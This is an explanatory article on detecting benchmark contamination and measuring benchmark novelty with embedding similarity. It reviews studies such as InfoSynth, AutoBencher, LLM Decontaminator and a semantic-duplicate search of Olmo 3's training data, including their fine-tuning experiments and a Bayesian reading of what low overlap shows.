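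To set a threshold for a particular encoder, a builder can write rewordings of 100 benchmark questions and measure how similar each is to its original. If 95 of them score above 0.82, a threshold of 0.82 will catch about 95% of rewordings of that kind. The builder should then run the same search on questions known to be unrelated to the reference dataset and count the false matches. Reporting the share at several thresholds, as Golchin and Wetter did from 0.7 to 0.99, shows how much the result depends on the threshold.

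### Similar questions with different answers

Some false matches will remain at any threshold, because two questions can have nearly the same wording but different answers. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, including Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840). Haas and colleagues used embeddings to identify these questions as highly similar and removed most of them.

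That was reasonable for their purpose, because 119 questions of this kind give one narrow subject too much weight. But it would give the wrong result as a test for contamination. Training a model on the year Motavita was founded doesn't enable it to answer the same question about Turbo, so the two questions aren't semantic duplicates.

Numbers and negations can cause the same error. Consider two invented medical questions:

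- "Can I take 1 gram of paracetamol four times a day?"
- "Can I take 4 grams of paracetamol four times a day?"

The first question's dose is the usual daily maximum for a healthy adult, while the second's is a dangerous overdose. Similarly, adding "not" to "Which painkillers are safe with warfarin?" reverses the answer without changing any other word.

A simple model shows why an encoder may place two questions close together when they differ by only one word. Suppose the encoder represents a ten-word question by the average of ten word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. If one word is replaced by another whose vector is at right angles to all ten, nine of the vectors stay the same, and the cosine similarity between the two questions is 9/10 = 0.9. The similarity is the same whether the new word is a synonym or changes the answer.

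Real encoders are more capable than this, because the vector for each word also depends on the words around it. Training can teach them to separate a question from its negation, but a builder shouldn't assume that it has. For example, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn unsafe requests into safe ones, yet with ST5-Base the edited prompts were still closer to the originals than many thresholds require.

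A benchmark builder can test whether an encoder distinguishes duplicates from false matches by writing two versions of each of 100 benchmark questions. The first rewords the question but keeps the answer, and the second keeps the wording except for a number, name or negation that changes the answer. If the second version often scores as high as the first in similarity to the original, no threshold on that encoder's scores will separate duplicates from false matches.

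In the paracetamol example, the number is the point of the question, but changing a number doesn't always produce a different problem. If Janet's ducks in the GSM8k question laid 20 eggs a day instead of 16, the answer would change but the method wouldn't. A model that had learned to solve one version could solve the other, so the changed version would still count as a semantic duplicate.

Comparing the answers helps with factual questions, since a town can't have been founded in both 1816 and 1840. It is less useful for arithmetic problems like Janet's, where a duplicate can have a different answer, and for yes-or-no questions, where unrelated questions often have the same answer. For these two types, someone has to read both questions and decide whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other.

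## Does a low score make a benchmark new?

An averaged similarity that is low compared with a suitable baseline is good evidence that a benchmark covers different topics from a reference dataset. But "new" can also mean that the benchmark's questions fall in regions of the embedding space where the reference dataset has few questions, or that the benchmark reveals something about models that existing benchmarks don't. A low average is weaker evidence that the questions fall in sparse regions, and hardly any evidence that the benchmark reveals something new about models.

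### New topics

The averaged similarity is an easy way to check how close two datasets are in topic, because a dataset's mean vector roughly summarises what its questions are about. The builder doesn't need to choose a threshold or run any language models on the benchmark. A few odd questions hardly affect the result, which is useful for comparing topics, although it makes copies harder to find.

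However, two datasets can have the same mean vector and still differ in topic. In this invented example, each dataset has 100 health questions, and all questions on a subject have the same vector of length 1:

| Subject | Vector | Reference questions | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 45 | 5 |
| Injuries | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 45 | 5 |
| Sleep | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 5 | 45 |
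| Diet | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 5 | 45 |

Drugs and injuries cancel out in the second number, and sleep and diet cancel out in the third. Both datasets therefore have the mean (0.8, 0, 0), and their averaged similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each dataset also scores 0.64 against itself, so even comparing the score with within-dataset similarity doesn't reveal that 90% of the benchmark is about subjects that make up only 10% of the reference dataset.

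The average doesn't show this difference because the two datasets differ in how they spread around the mean. The reference questions vary mostly in the second number and the benchmark questions mostly in the third. Real questions are unlikely to cancel out this exactly. With 1,024 numbers per embedding, a change of topic from drugs and injuries to sleep and diet would almost certainly move the mean too.

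### Comparing whole distributions

*InfoSynth* defines novelty as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new dataset's embeddings from the old one's. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a list of subjects, it is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

where q(x) is the share of new questions on subject x and p(x) is the share of old ones. It is 0 if the shares are identical, and large if many new questions are on subjects that were rare before. In the example, drugs and injuries each contribute 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.45), and sleep and diet each contribute 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.05). The total is 1.76, so KL divergence picks up the difference that the average missed.

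Embeddings don't come sorted into subjects, so *InfoSynth* estimates the divergence from distances between questions. For each new question i, it finds the distance ρᵢ to the fourth-nearest other new question and the distance νᵢ to the fourth-nearest old question. If νᵢ is larger, old questions are sparser than new ones in that region. With m new questions, n old questions and d numbers per embedding, the estimate is

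D ≈ (d/m) Σᵢ ln(νᵢ / ρᵢ) + ln(n / (m − 1))

The last term corrects for the sizes of the datasets. Such estimates become unreliable when vectors have many components, so *InfoSynth* first uses a method called UMAP to reduce the encoder's 768 components, and recommends keeping 8 to 12. It runs UMAP on all the datasets together so that their positions remain comparable.

*InfoSynth* tested the measure on programming datasets whose relationships were already known. The harder collections LeetCode and APPS had high novelty relative to MBPP's short Python exercises, while HumanEval, which resembles MBPP, had low novelty. MBPP had high novelty relative to all 3,511 LeetCode problems, while LeetCode's own topic subsets had low novelty. This is a reasonable sanity check, but the cases are easy, and an averaged similarity might have put them in the same order.

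The size of the estimate means little by itself, partly because it depends on how many numbers each embedding has. If the two datasets are of equal size and the fourth-nearest old question is always 20% further away than the fourth-nearest new one, the estimate is about 8 × ln 1.2 = 1.5 with 8 numbers per embedding and 2.2 with 12. The estimate can also fall below zero, as it did for the LeetCode subsets, although a true KL divergence can't. *InfoSynth* therefore recommends using the measure only to compare datasets with one another. The datasets' ranking stayed much the same when the encoder and settings changed.

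A more basic problem is that KL divergence can be high just because a benchmark is narrow. If all 100 benchmark questions in the example were about drugs, the divergence would be ln(1/0.45) = 0.80, even though drugs are one of the reference dataset's main subjects. In the estimate, ρᵢ gets smaller when the new questions are closer together, which raises the novelty.

This may explain an odd result from *InfoSynth*'s problem generator. One version wrote three candidate problems at a time and kept the two with the lowest cosine similarity to the existing ones. According to the chart captions, this made the datasets more diverse but less novel, although according to the main text both measures improved. Choosing problems unlike those already generated spreads the new dataset out, which increases ρᵢ and can reduce the dataset's measured novelty.

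The estimate is also poor at detecting copies. In theory, fresh questions from the same source as the old ones score about 0. An exact copy of the old dataset scores only about a third of a point lower, because each copy takes up just one of the four neighbour places. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't directly address how to create contamination-free benchmarks.

### Coverage and novelty

Another approach is to count how many questions have a close match in the other dataset. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, do this for POLARIS, a system that turns written safety policies into harmful requests for testing models. They report two scores for each existing safety benchmark:

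- Coverage is the share of the existing benchmark's requests that have a close match among the generated ones.
- Novelty is the share of generated requests that have no close match in the existing benchmark.

Both scores give more weight to unusual requests, so that a cluster of near-identical ones doesn't dominate. A request's weight is proportional to its distance from its 15th-nearest neighbour in its own dataset. Suppose a benchmark has four requests, with distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. If the generated set matches the first three but not the last, unweighted coverage is 75% and weighted coverage is 30%.

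A match counts as close if its cosine distance is within a threshold. Lu and colleagues report results for three thresholds. These are the results for HarmBench:

| Distance threshold | Equivalent similarity | Coverage of HarmBench | Novelty relative to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 45.15% | 96.00% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.91% | 78.38% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 93.21% | 35.26% |

At the loosest threshold, the generated requests cover nearly all of HarmBench, yet 35.26% of the generated set, by weight, is novel. Coverage is a share of HarmBench, while novelty is a share of the generated set, so a large set can include a close match for every HarmBench request and still contain many requests on other topics.

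The 45.15% at a similarity of 0.6 is better evidence of real overlap than the 93.21% at 0.4, which chance matches could inflate. Suppose random requests behave like Kim and colleagues' random prompts with SBERT-all, which had an average similarity of 0.092 and a standard deviation of 0.109. If the similarities are normally distributed, about 1 random pair in 420 would reach 0.4. POLARIS wrote 28,660 requests in a cost test, so a HarmBench request would have, on average, nearly 70 chance matches among them at 0.4 and fewer than 0.05 at 0.6.

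For novelty, by contrast, the loosest threshold is the strictest test, because a generated request counts as novel only if no HarmBench request is even moderately similar to it. The 35.26% figure measures novelty relative to HarmBench alone. At the same threshold, only 6.22% of the generated set is novel relative to AirBench, another safety benchmark, so no more than 6.22% can be novel relative to all the existing benchmarks combined.

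The figure also depends on which model writes the requests. With a larger model, novelty relative to HarmBench rose to 52.54% and coverage fell to 79.72%. In an experiment on the system's components, the complete version had a novelty of 28.83% instead of 35.26%, so a small difference in novelty between two datasets is weak evidence that one is newer than the other.

### New information about models

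None of these measures considers how models perform on the questions. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, call a dataset novel if it ranks models differently from existing datasets. They calculate novelty in three steps:

1. Test a group of models on the new dataset and on the existing ones.
2. Find the weighted sum of the existing scores that best predicts the new scores.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores, and subtract it from 1.

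If existing scores perfectly predict how a new benchmark ranks models, its novelty is 0. Li and colleagues cite MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, as a benchmark with little novelty because its ranking of models has a 94% correlation with that of ARC, an older benchmark.

AutoBencher searches for topics with high novelty. GPT-4 proposes topics and writes questions about them, using sources such as Wikipedia articles that the tested models can't see. The system then favours topics that are difficult, separate the models well and rank them in unexpected ways. Li and colleagues tested 17 models and compared the results with datasets written by people:

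| Domain | Novelty of existing datasets | Novelty of AutoBencher datasets |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.84 |

The AutoBencher paper reports that its method reduced the rank correlation by 27%. This seems to mean 27 percentage points, because the average drop in history, economics and science was 0.27.

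One of the topics was Fordism, the system of mass production named after the carmaker Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on the existing economics datasets but came 16th on Fordism, while the small model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. Questions about Fordism are economics questions, so their averaged similarity to an economics benchmark might be unremarkable, even though the models' answers to them provide new information.

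Unusual rankings can also come from noise. A benchmark with a randomly generated answer key would rank models almost at random, so it would score very high on novelty. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which predicts scores on each benchmark from the others, acknowledges that a poor prediction can reflect measurement error instead of distinct information. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues use about 50 questions to choose a topic, then generate 300 to 500 for the final dataset. The larger dataset lowers the standard deviation of the novelty score from about 0.095 to 0.035, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains in the table.

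The prediction step also needs enough models relative to the number of existing datasets. With 17 models, 16 datasets and a constant are generally enough to fit any set of scores exactly, which makes the novelty 0 whatever the new dataset contains. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) avoids this by averaging the new dataset's rank correlations with the existing ones. Its novelty score is (1 − average correlation)/2, so 0.5 means no correlation on average and 1 means the rankings are reversed.

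*The Facade of Truth* applies the formula to its own test of whether models believe false claims supported by invented evidence. The published ranks give the test a novelty of about 0.64, compared with about 0.10 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But the comparison covers only five models. The test has a correlation of −0.4 with three of the four existing benchmarks, and a random ordering of five models would produce a correlation that low about a quarter of the time.

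### Different words, same skill

A benchmark can have a low averaged similarity to a reference dataset and still test the same skill. Consider two invented problems:

- "Ana's ducks lay 16 eggs. She keeps 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn?"
- "A clinic receives 16 vaccine doses. It reserves 7 and charges $2 for each of the others. What is its income?"

Both answers are (16 − 7) × 2 = $18. Rewriting a whole set of farm problems as clinic problems could lower the averaged similarity considerably, but models that did well on one set would probably do well on the other.

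Results from real models show that a change of topic can matter little. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measures how many independent patterns models' results contain. This number, the effective dimensionality, is 1 if every part of a benchmark ranks models the same way and 2 if two independent patterns contribute equally. If one pattern accounts for 95% of the variation and another for 5%, it is 1/(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.1.

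MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which range from biology to economics, have the same value. An encoder could easily separate these subjects, but models rank almost identically across them. Individual questions vary more, with an effective dimensionality of 6.8. Sha and Zhao conclude that differences in task structure add more breadth than differences in topic.

These results depend on which models are compared. Scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. A builder who reports that a benchmark ranks models in a new way should therefore name the models and check whether the result holds for other groups.

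*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures the similarity of questions' texts and, separately, how similarly models perform on them. It argues for using both measures because each reveals overlaps that the other misses. A benchmark builder could do the same for whole benchmarks by reporting topical closeness and rank correlations.

Few new benchmarks are likely to produce very surprising scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model largely determine its results. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the others with a median error of 3.93 points, which is accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands but not to distinguish models a point or two apart.

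Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails or whether it may have seen the test data. GSM1k was useful for detecting possible contamination because it closely resembled GSM8k.

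## Does embedding search find test questions in real training data?

Embedding search can find test questions in real training data if it retrieves many matches for each question, not just the closest, and a person or language model then judges which are duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's published training data and found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and about 76% of CodeForces problems. When they trained models on duplicates of half a benchmark, scores often rose on the other half too.

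### Candidates first, then a judge

In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed LLM Decontaminator, a tool that finds the training texts closest to each test question, then uses a strong model such as GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same question reworded.

They added the second step because no single similarity threshold worked across the 57 subjects of MMLU. A threshold of 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses reworded sociology questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would flag many pairs of different algebra questions.

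The comparison of methods used 100 pairs of a question and its rewording, and 100 random pairs. The table shows F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates) with recall (the share of real duplicates that were flagged).

| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English encoder | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
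| Embeddings, multilingual encoder | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The English encoder beats the language model in two subjects, but random pairs are an easy test. A real search returns the closest texts in a large corpus, which are much harder than random pairs to tell apart from duplicates.

Yang and colleagues then searched samples of three public pretraining collections and found rewordings of 8.5% to 18.9% of HumanEval's 164 Python problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems. Test questions can therefore enter a training set without anyone copying them from the web.

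Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared solutions instead of questions, using string matching and a tool for detecting plagiarised code. They searched two public collections and found matches for 3.6% to 20.8% of the solutions in MBPP and HumanEval, depending on the benchmark and the collection. When MBPP problems were ranked by how closely their solutions matched, StarCoderBase, which was trained on one of those collections, solved 72% of the top tenth and 22% of the bottom tenth.

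Models trained on the other collection generally did worse on the MBPP problems that appeared in StarCoderBase's training data than on the rest. Those problems were probably not just easier ones with more copies online, so this is fairly good evidence that exposure to them helped StarCoderBase.

### The search through Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues compared each test problem with far more text, about 350 million texts by their count. These included the 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text, about 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

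For each problem, Spiesberger and colleagues examined the 100 closest texts in each part of the training data. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label thousands of these problem-text pairs, then trained two smaller models on the labels to recognise duplicates, one for each programming benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked Gemini against pairs they had labeled by hand, running it ten times on each. On CodeForces, it missed 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, but it never counted an unrelated pair as a duplicate. On MBPP, it missed 16.5% of the special cases and counted 5% of the unrelated pairs as duplicates. They conclude that these errors make their totals too low.

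That conclusion is less secure for the share of CodeForces problems with at least one duplicate. One false alarm among 100 matches is enough to count a problem, so even a model that is very accurate on single pairs can noticeably inflate the share. In its own test, the smaller CodeForces model found 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other pairs. If it makes false alarms at that rate, and independently, a problem with 100 unrelated matches has a 54% chance of at least one. A final check by a language model on selected matches should remove some of these false alarms, and 3 errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

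The results differed greatly between benchmarks:

- **MBPP:** every problem had a duplicate. For 90% of the problems, the closest match was already one.
- **CodeForces:** about 76% of the problems had a duplicate, and hard problems had them nearly as often as easy ones. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4%.
- **ZebraLogic**, a set of logic puzzles: the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that phase of training, which Spiesberger and colleagues attribute mainly to the copies.
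- **MuSR**, a set of reasoning problems, of which they used the murder mysteries: the highest similarity was about 0.4, and they found no duplicates.

A search that examined only the closest match would have missed well over half of the affected CodeForces problems. Yang and colleagues examined only the closest match in CodeAlpaca, so their 12.8% may be too low.

### What counted as a duplicate

Most of the duplicates were not rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,150 confirmed pairs for CodeForces and 1,200 for MBPP by type:

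| Relation of training text to test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Translation or complementary problem | 3.5% | 13.0% |

One MBPP problem is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, so a programmer who knows how to solve the training problem needs only that step to solve the MBPP one.

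Whether this is contamination or ordinary learning is open to dispute. To pass the final check, a training problem only had to give significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which is a looser standard than the strict definition of a semantic duplicate. Only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs are near-copies, paraphrases or translations, so if only those counted as duplicates, the share would likely be well below 76%.

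String filters miss nearly all of these pairs, yet string matching is the only method developers name in the nine model reports Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed. Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a filter based on meaning but doesn't describe it.

### How similarity relates to duplication

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how often a match at a given similarity was a real duplicate, using 128,408 pairs:

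| Cosine similarity | Share of pairs that are duplicates |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35 | Under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Rises steeply |
| Above 0.8 | 60–85% |

Similarity is therefore a good guide to where duplicates are likely, but even above 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the matches are not duplicates. All the pairs in the table came from the closest matches to a test problem, so those with low similarity are weak candidates rather than random pairs.

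A high threshold can also miss most duplicates, because very similar pairs are scarce. Suppose a search returns 100 matches above 0.8, of which 70% are duplicates, and 5,000 matches near 0.5, of which 10% are. A threshold of 0.8 would catch 70 duplicates and miss 500. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, but that range applies to their encoder and texts.

### Grades of overlap

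A single yes or no hides large differences between an exact equivalent and a problem that merely uses the same method. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, sort pairs of programming tasks into four grades:

| Grade | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
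| Shared logic | Return the longest string, settling ties alphabetically | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path through a network |

Their system first has a language model rewrite all task descriptions in the same plain style, then embeds them. It labels pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or more as identical and those at 0.6 or less as unrelated. A language model grades the pairs in between. Finally, the system discards trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because these appear in many tutorials.

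Di and colleagues tested the system on 540 pairs they had graded by hand. All the pairs had a similarity above 0.5, yet 51% were unrelated and only 5% were functionally identical. With GPT-5 as the judge, the system's average F1 score over the four grades was 0.91, compared with 0.37 for similarity thresholds alone.

Thresholds also did badly at the simpler task of separating unrelated pairs from all the others, with an F1 of 0.58, while flagging all 540 pairs would have scored 0.66. The comparison is difficult for embeddings because random and obviously different pairs had already been removed, but a benchmark builder reading down a list of close matches faces the same situation.

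Embeddings still helped narrow the search. They cut the pairs sent to GPT-5 from 171,654 to 13,489 and the cost from about $1,636 to $129, with no loss of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues' LLM Decontaminator raised no false alarms on these pairs but found only 17% of the related ones, or about 45 of 265, of which only 29 were functionally identical. The low figure probably reflects a stricter definition of a duplicate more than a failure to detect duplicates, because Di and colleagues counted shared logic as contamination, while the older tool checks for the same question in different words.

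The filter for trivial tasks raises a similar issue for MBPP. Many of its problems are simple, such as finding the volume of a sphere or picking out the even numbers in a list. Duplicates of these exist wherever people learn to program, so the 100% figure partly reflects how ordinary the problems are. The duplicates still matter to someone who wants to know whether the score measures the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

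### Why an average would miss them

Even when a test question has many duplicates, they make up a tiny fraction of the corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues drew 100 texts at random from the 0.1% closest to each MBPP problem, and on average 40 were duplicates. That is about 4 duplicates in every 10,000 texts in the corpus (0.4 × 0.001). For CodeForces, they found a few duplicates per problem on average among about 350 million texts.

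Suppose an ordinary pair has a similarity of 0.20 and a duplicate pair 0.70. The duplicates then raise the averaged similarity between the benchmark and the corpus by this much:

- MBPP: 0.0004 × 0.50 = 0.0002
- CodeForces, with three duplicates per problem: (3 / 350,000,000) × 0.50 ≈ 0.000000004

A different random sample would usually change the score by more than either amount. A builder could compare CodeForces with the entire corpus, get a low average, and not know that three-quarters of the problems have a duplicate in the corpus.

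A random sample of 1,077 texts, the size Hosseini and colleagues used, would contain on average about 0.4 duplicates of a given MBPP problem and about 0.004 duplicates across all 468 CodeForces problems.

The MBPP rate of 4 in 10,000 is uncertain. It implies about 140,000 duplicates per problem across 350 million texts, but an appendix to the paper gives a number between tens and one hundred. The smaller number may cover only the matches that the judge examined. If it covers the whole corpus, duplicates are much rarer than the rate implies, and the average is even less likely to reveal them.

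### Training on half a benchmark

Yang and colleagues raised Llama 2 13B's MMLU score from 54.8% to 85.9% by training it on rewordings of every test question, as they had done with GSM8k.

Spiesberger and colleagues made duplicates of only half of each benchmark, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them, and also tested it on the other half. For MuSR, they kept the clues and the culprit of each murder mystery and generated a new story around them. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on training texts with similar embeddings that were not duplicates. These are the scores on the held-out half, or on the whole benchmark for the starting model and the control:

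| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates of half the mysteries raised the score on the other half by 20 points or more, as much as exact copies did. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't help. The MBPP gain of 7 points is less certain, because the starting model's scores on the two halves already differed by about 6 points.

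Similar texts produced almost no gain on any benchmark. This supports the view that gains come from duplication rather than closeness of topic, but the MuSR control is weak because no text in the corpus had a similarity to MuSR much above 0.4. A better control would use new murder mysteries by other writers, with a different kind of plot.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on one benchmark's style of question but not on related benchmarks. After training on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 scored between 28% and 30% on True Detective, another set of detective puzzles, compared with 28.3% before. They acknowledge that their control benchmarks are weak, and True Detective may be too hard for this model to show a modest improvement. However, training on MBPP duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, another control, from 55.3% to 67.0%,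 which they think may be due to the quality of the duplicates.

### A more realistic dose

In ordinary training, duplicates are mixed with a great deal of other text. To imitate this, Spiesberger and colleagues took 10,000 clean training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. They fine-tuned three models on the mixture, and three more on clean examples only. On the 125 mysteries without duplicates, the results were:

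| Model | Clean data, 10 passes | With duplicates, 10 passes | Gain after 10 passes | Gain after 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 | 12.6 |

After ten passes through the data, all three models gained 10 or 11 points on mysteries they had never seen in any form, and 13 to 17 points on mysteries with duplicates in the data. Exact copies helped no more than semantic duplicates on the unseen mysteries, so a developer who removed only verbatim copies could leave most of the gain on unseen mysteries in place.

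The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, but an earlier abstract of the *soft contamination* study reported a gain of 13 to 19 points on held-out questions.

The experiment's "realistic" contamination probably overstates the effect of accidental contamination on a benchmark of unusual questions. Each question had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, so duplicates of MuSR questions made up 5% of the training data, and the models saw each one ten times. Spiesberger and colleagues took the rate from MBPP, whose simple problems are common online. The whole search found only a few duplicates of each CodeForces problem and none of the MuSR questions.

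Part of the gain may also come from learning the format. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and Olmo 3 started at 49.8% on the held-out half. A model at that level can improve a lot by learning how clues are hidden in these stories. That ability is real but narrow, so improvement that comes from it doesn't show better reasoning in general.

All the corpus results come from one model family. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated just because its openness made the search possible. They expect larger corpora to contain more duplicates, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that test sets have entered the pretraining data of other recent models. But the 76% figure doesn't directly apply to a model with different training data, or to a benchmark of medical questions, where a duplicate would be a question with the same answer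 rather than a program with the same algorithm.

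## What does low overlap say about training data nobody can inspect?

Low overlap with a few public datasets is almost no evidence that a model hasn't trained on a benchmark's questions. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, but most developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to search text that resembles the training corpus or look for traces of the questions in the model's behaviour. Both approaches give better evidence than a similarity score, but neither can prove that a model hasn't seen the questions.

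### Text outside the comparison

Low overlap with several public datasets is weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on a benchmark's questions. Developers train on public text, but the reference datasets contain only a tiny part of the text that could give the answers away. The evidence would be good if they contained nearly all of it.

A builder compares the benchmark with only a few datasets. Hosseini and colleagues tested AlpaCare, a model fine-tuned on the MedInstruct-52k dataset, but left that dataset out of their comparison even though their paper names it. Even for the three datasets they chose, the random samples would miss most copies of benchmark items.

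Questions can also come from web pages, textbooks or forums that no dataset includes, like the eight AIME problems that were already online. The medical questions came from a private chat log, which is an advantage because no web crawler could read it. But a user may have also posted the same question on a forum or copied it from a website, and thousands of people have probably asked common questions like whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin.

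Developers also train on text that isn't on the open web, such as licensed books, text written by other models and, in some cases, conversations with users. This matters for the medical benchmark because Hosseini and colleagues sent the users' queries to OpenAI's models to filter, correct and embed them, rate their difficulty, and answer some of them. They don't say whether OpenAI kept the text.

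Hosseini and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 that they used to correct the questions, and it can't have learned from those requests because they arrived after its training. It's less clear whether GPT-4o could have. The GPT-4 evaluation took place before GPT-4o came out, so OpenAI had received at least some of the questions by then, although GPT-4o's training may already have ended. The answer depends on when that training ended and on OpenAI's terms for using such requests, which comparing the questions with Reddit posts can't establish.

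### After release

Hosseini and colleagues then published the questions on GitHub. This didn't change the questions' similarity scores, but any model trained after that date may have seen the benchmark itself. They also published the doctors' judgements of which answers were better, so a later model could learn the preferred answers along with the questions, a more serious leak than the questions alone.

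*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, also lost some of its protection against contamination when it was released. A professor had written its 30 proof problems for university courses and had never put them online. Of its 150 code-breaking challenges, 65 had no official solution on the web. Wang and colleagues released the problems along with a solution to every challenge.

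*Infini-gram mini* shows how benchmarks get into newer web text by searching several large text collections for test questions. The table gives the share of questions it labelled dirty, meaning mostly or entirely present in the collection. The Pile ends in 2020 and DCLM-baseline in 2022, while the last two columns are consecutive web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
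|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| SQuAD | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |

The 2024 exam could not have been in the two older collections, because they predate it. The row for SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, shows how much the result can change from one crawl to the next. A builder who checked only the first 2025 crawl would have thought SQuAD was nearly free of contamination.

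*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that this kind of contamination is a property of a training run, so nobody can certify at release that a benchmark is free of it. The developer who publishes a model's score is in the best position to disclose it.

### The inference as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows how much a low average should change someone's mind:

odds of contamination afterwards = odds before × P(low average if contaminated) / P(low average if clean)

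The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a builder starts with a 30% suspicion that a model trained on a tenth of the benchmark's questions, which is odds of 3 to 7. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Evidence | Probability if contaminated | Probability if clean | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low average against three public datasets | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 30% |
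| The same, if slightly informative | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 29% |
| No duplicates in a search of the whole training corpus | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 4% |

The first row is close to the real situation. If the leaked questions are in the training corpus but not in the reference datasets, they don't affect the score. A contaminated benchmark is then as likely to have a low average as a clean one, so a low average should not change how much the builder suspects contamination.

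The ratio could even be above 1. A builder who takes questions from an obscure but public forum may end up with a contaminated benchmark that has a low average. GSM1k was the opposite case, since its problems were new but closely resembled a public dataset. If most benchmarks with low averages were like the forum example, a low average would be a reason to suspect contamination more.

### When overlap is informative

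Overlap is good evidence when the reference dataset is the training set. For example, AlpaCare was fine-tuned on MedInstruct-52k, so a builder could search that dataset for the entries most similar to each medical question and read the best candidates. If none matched, AlpaCare probably didn't learn the questions during fine-tuning. The search wouldn't cover the text that the underlying Llama model was trained on earlier.

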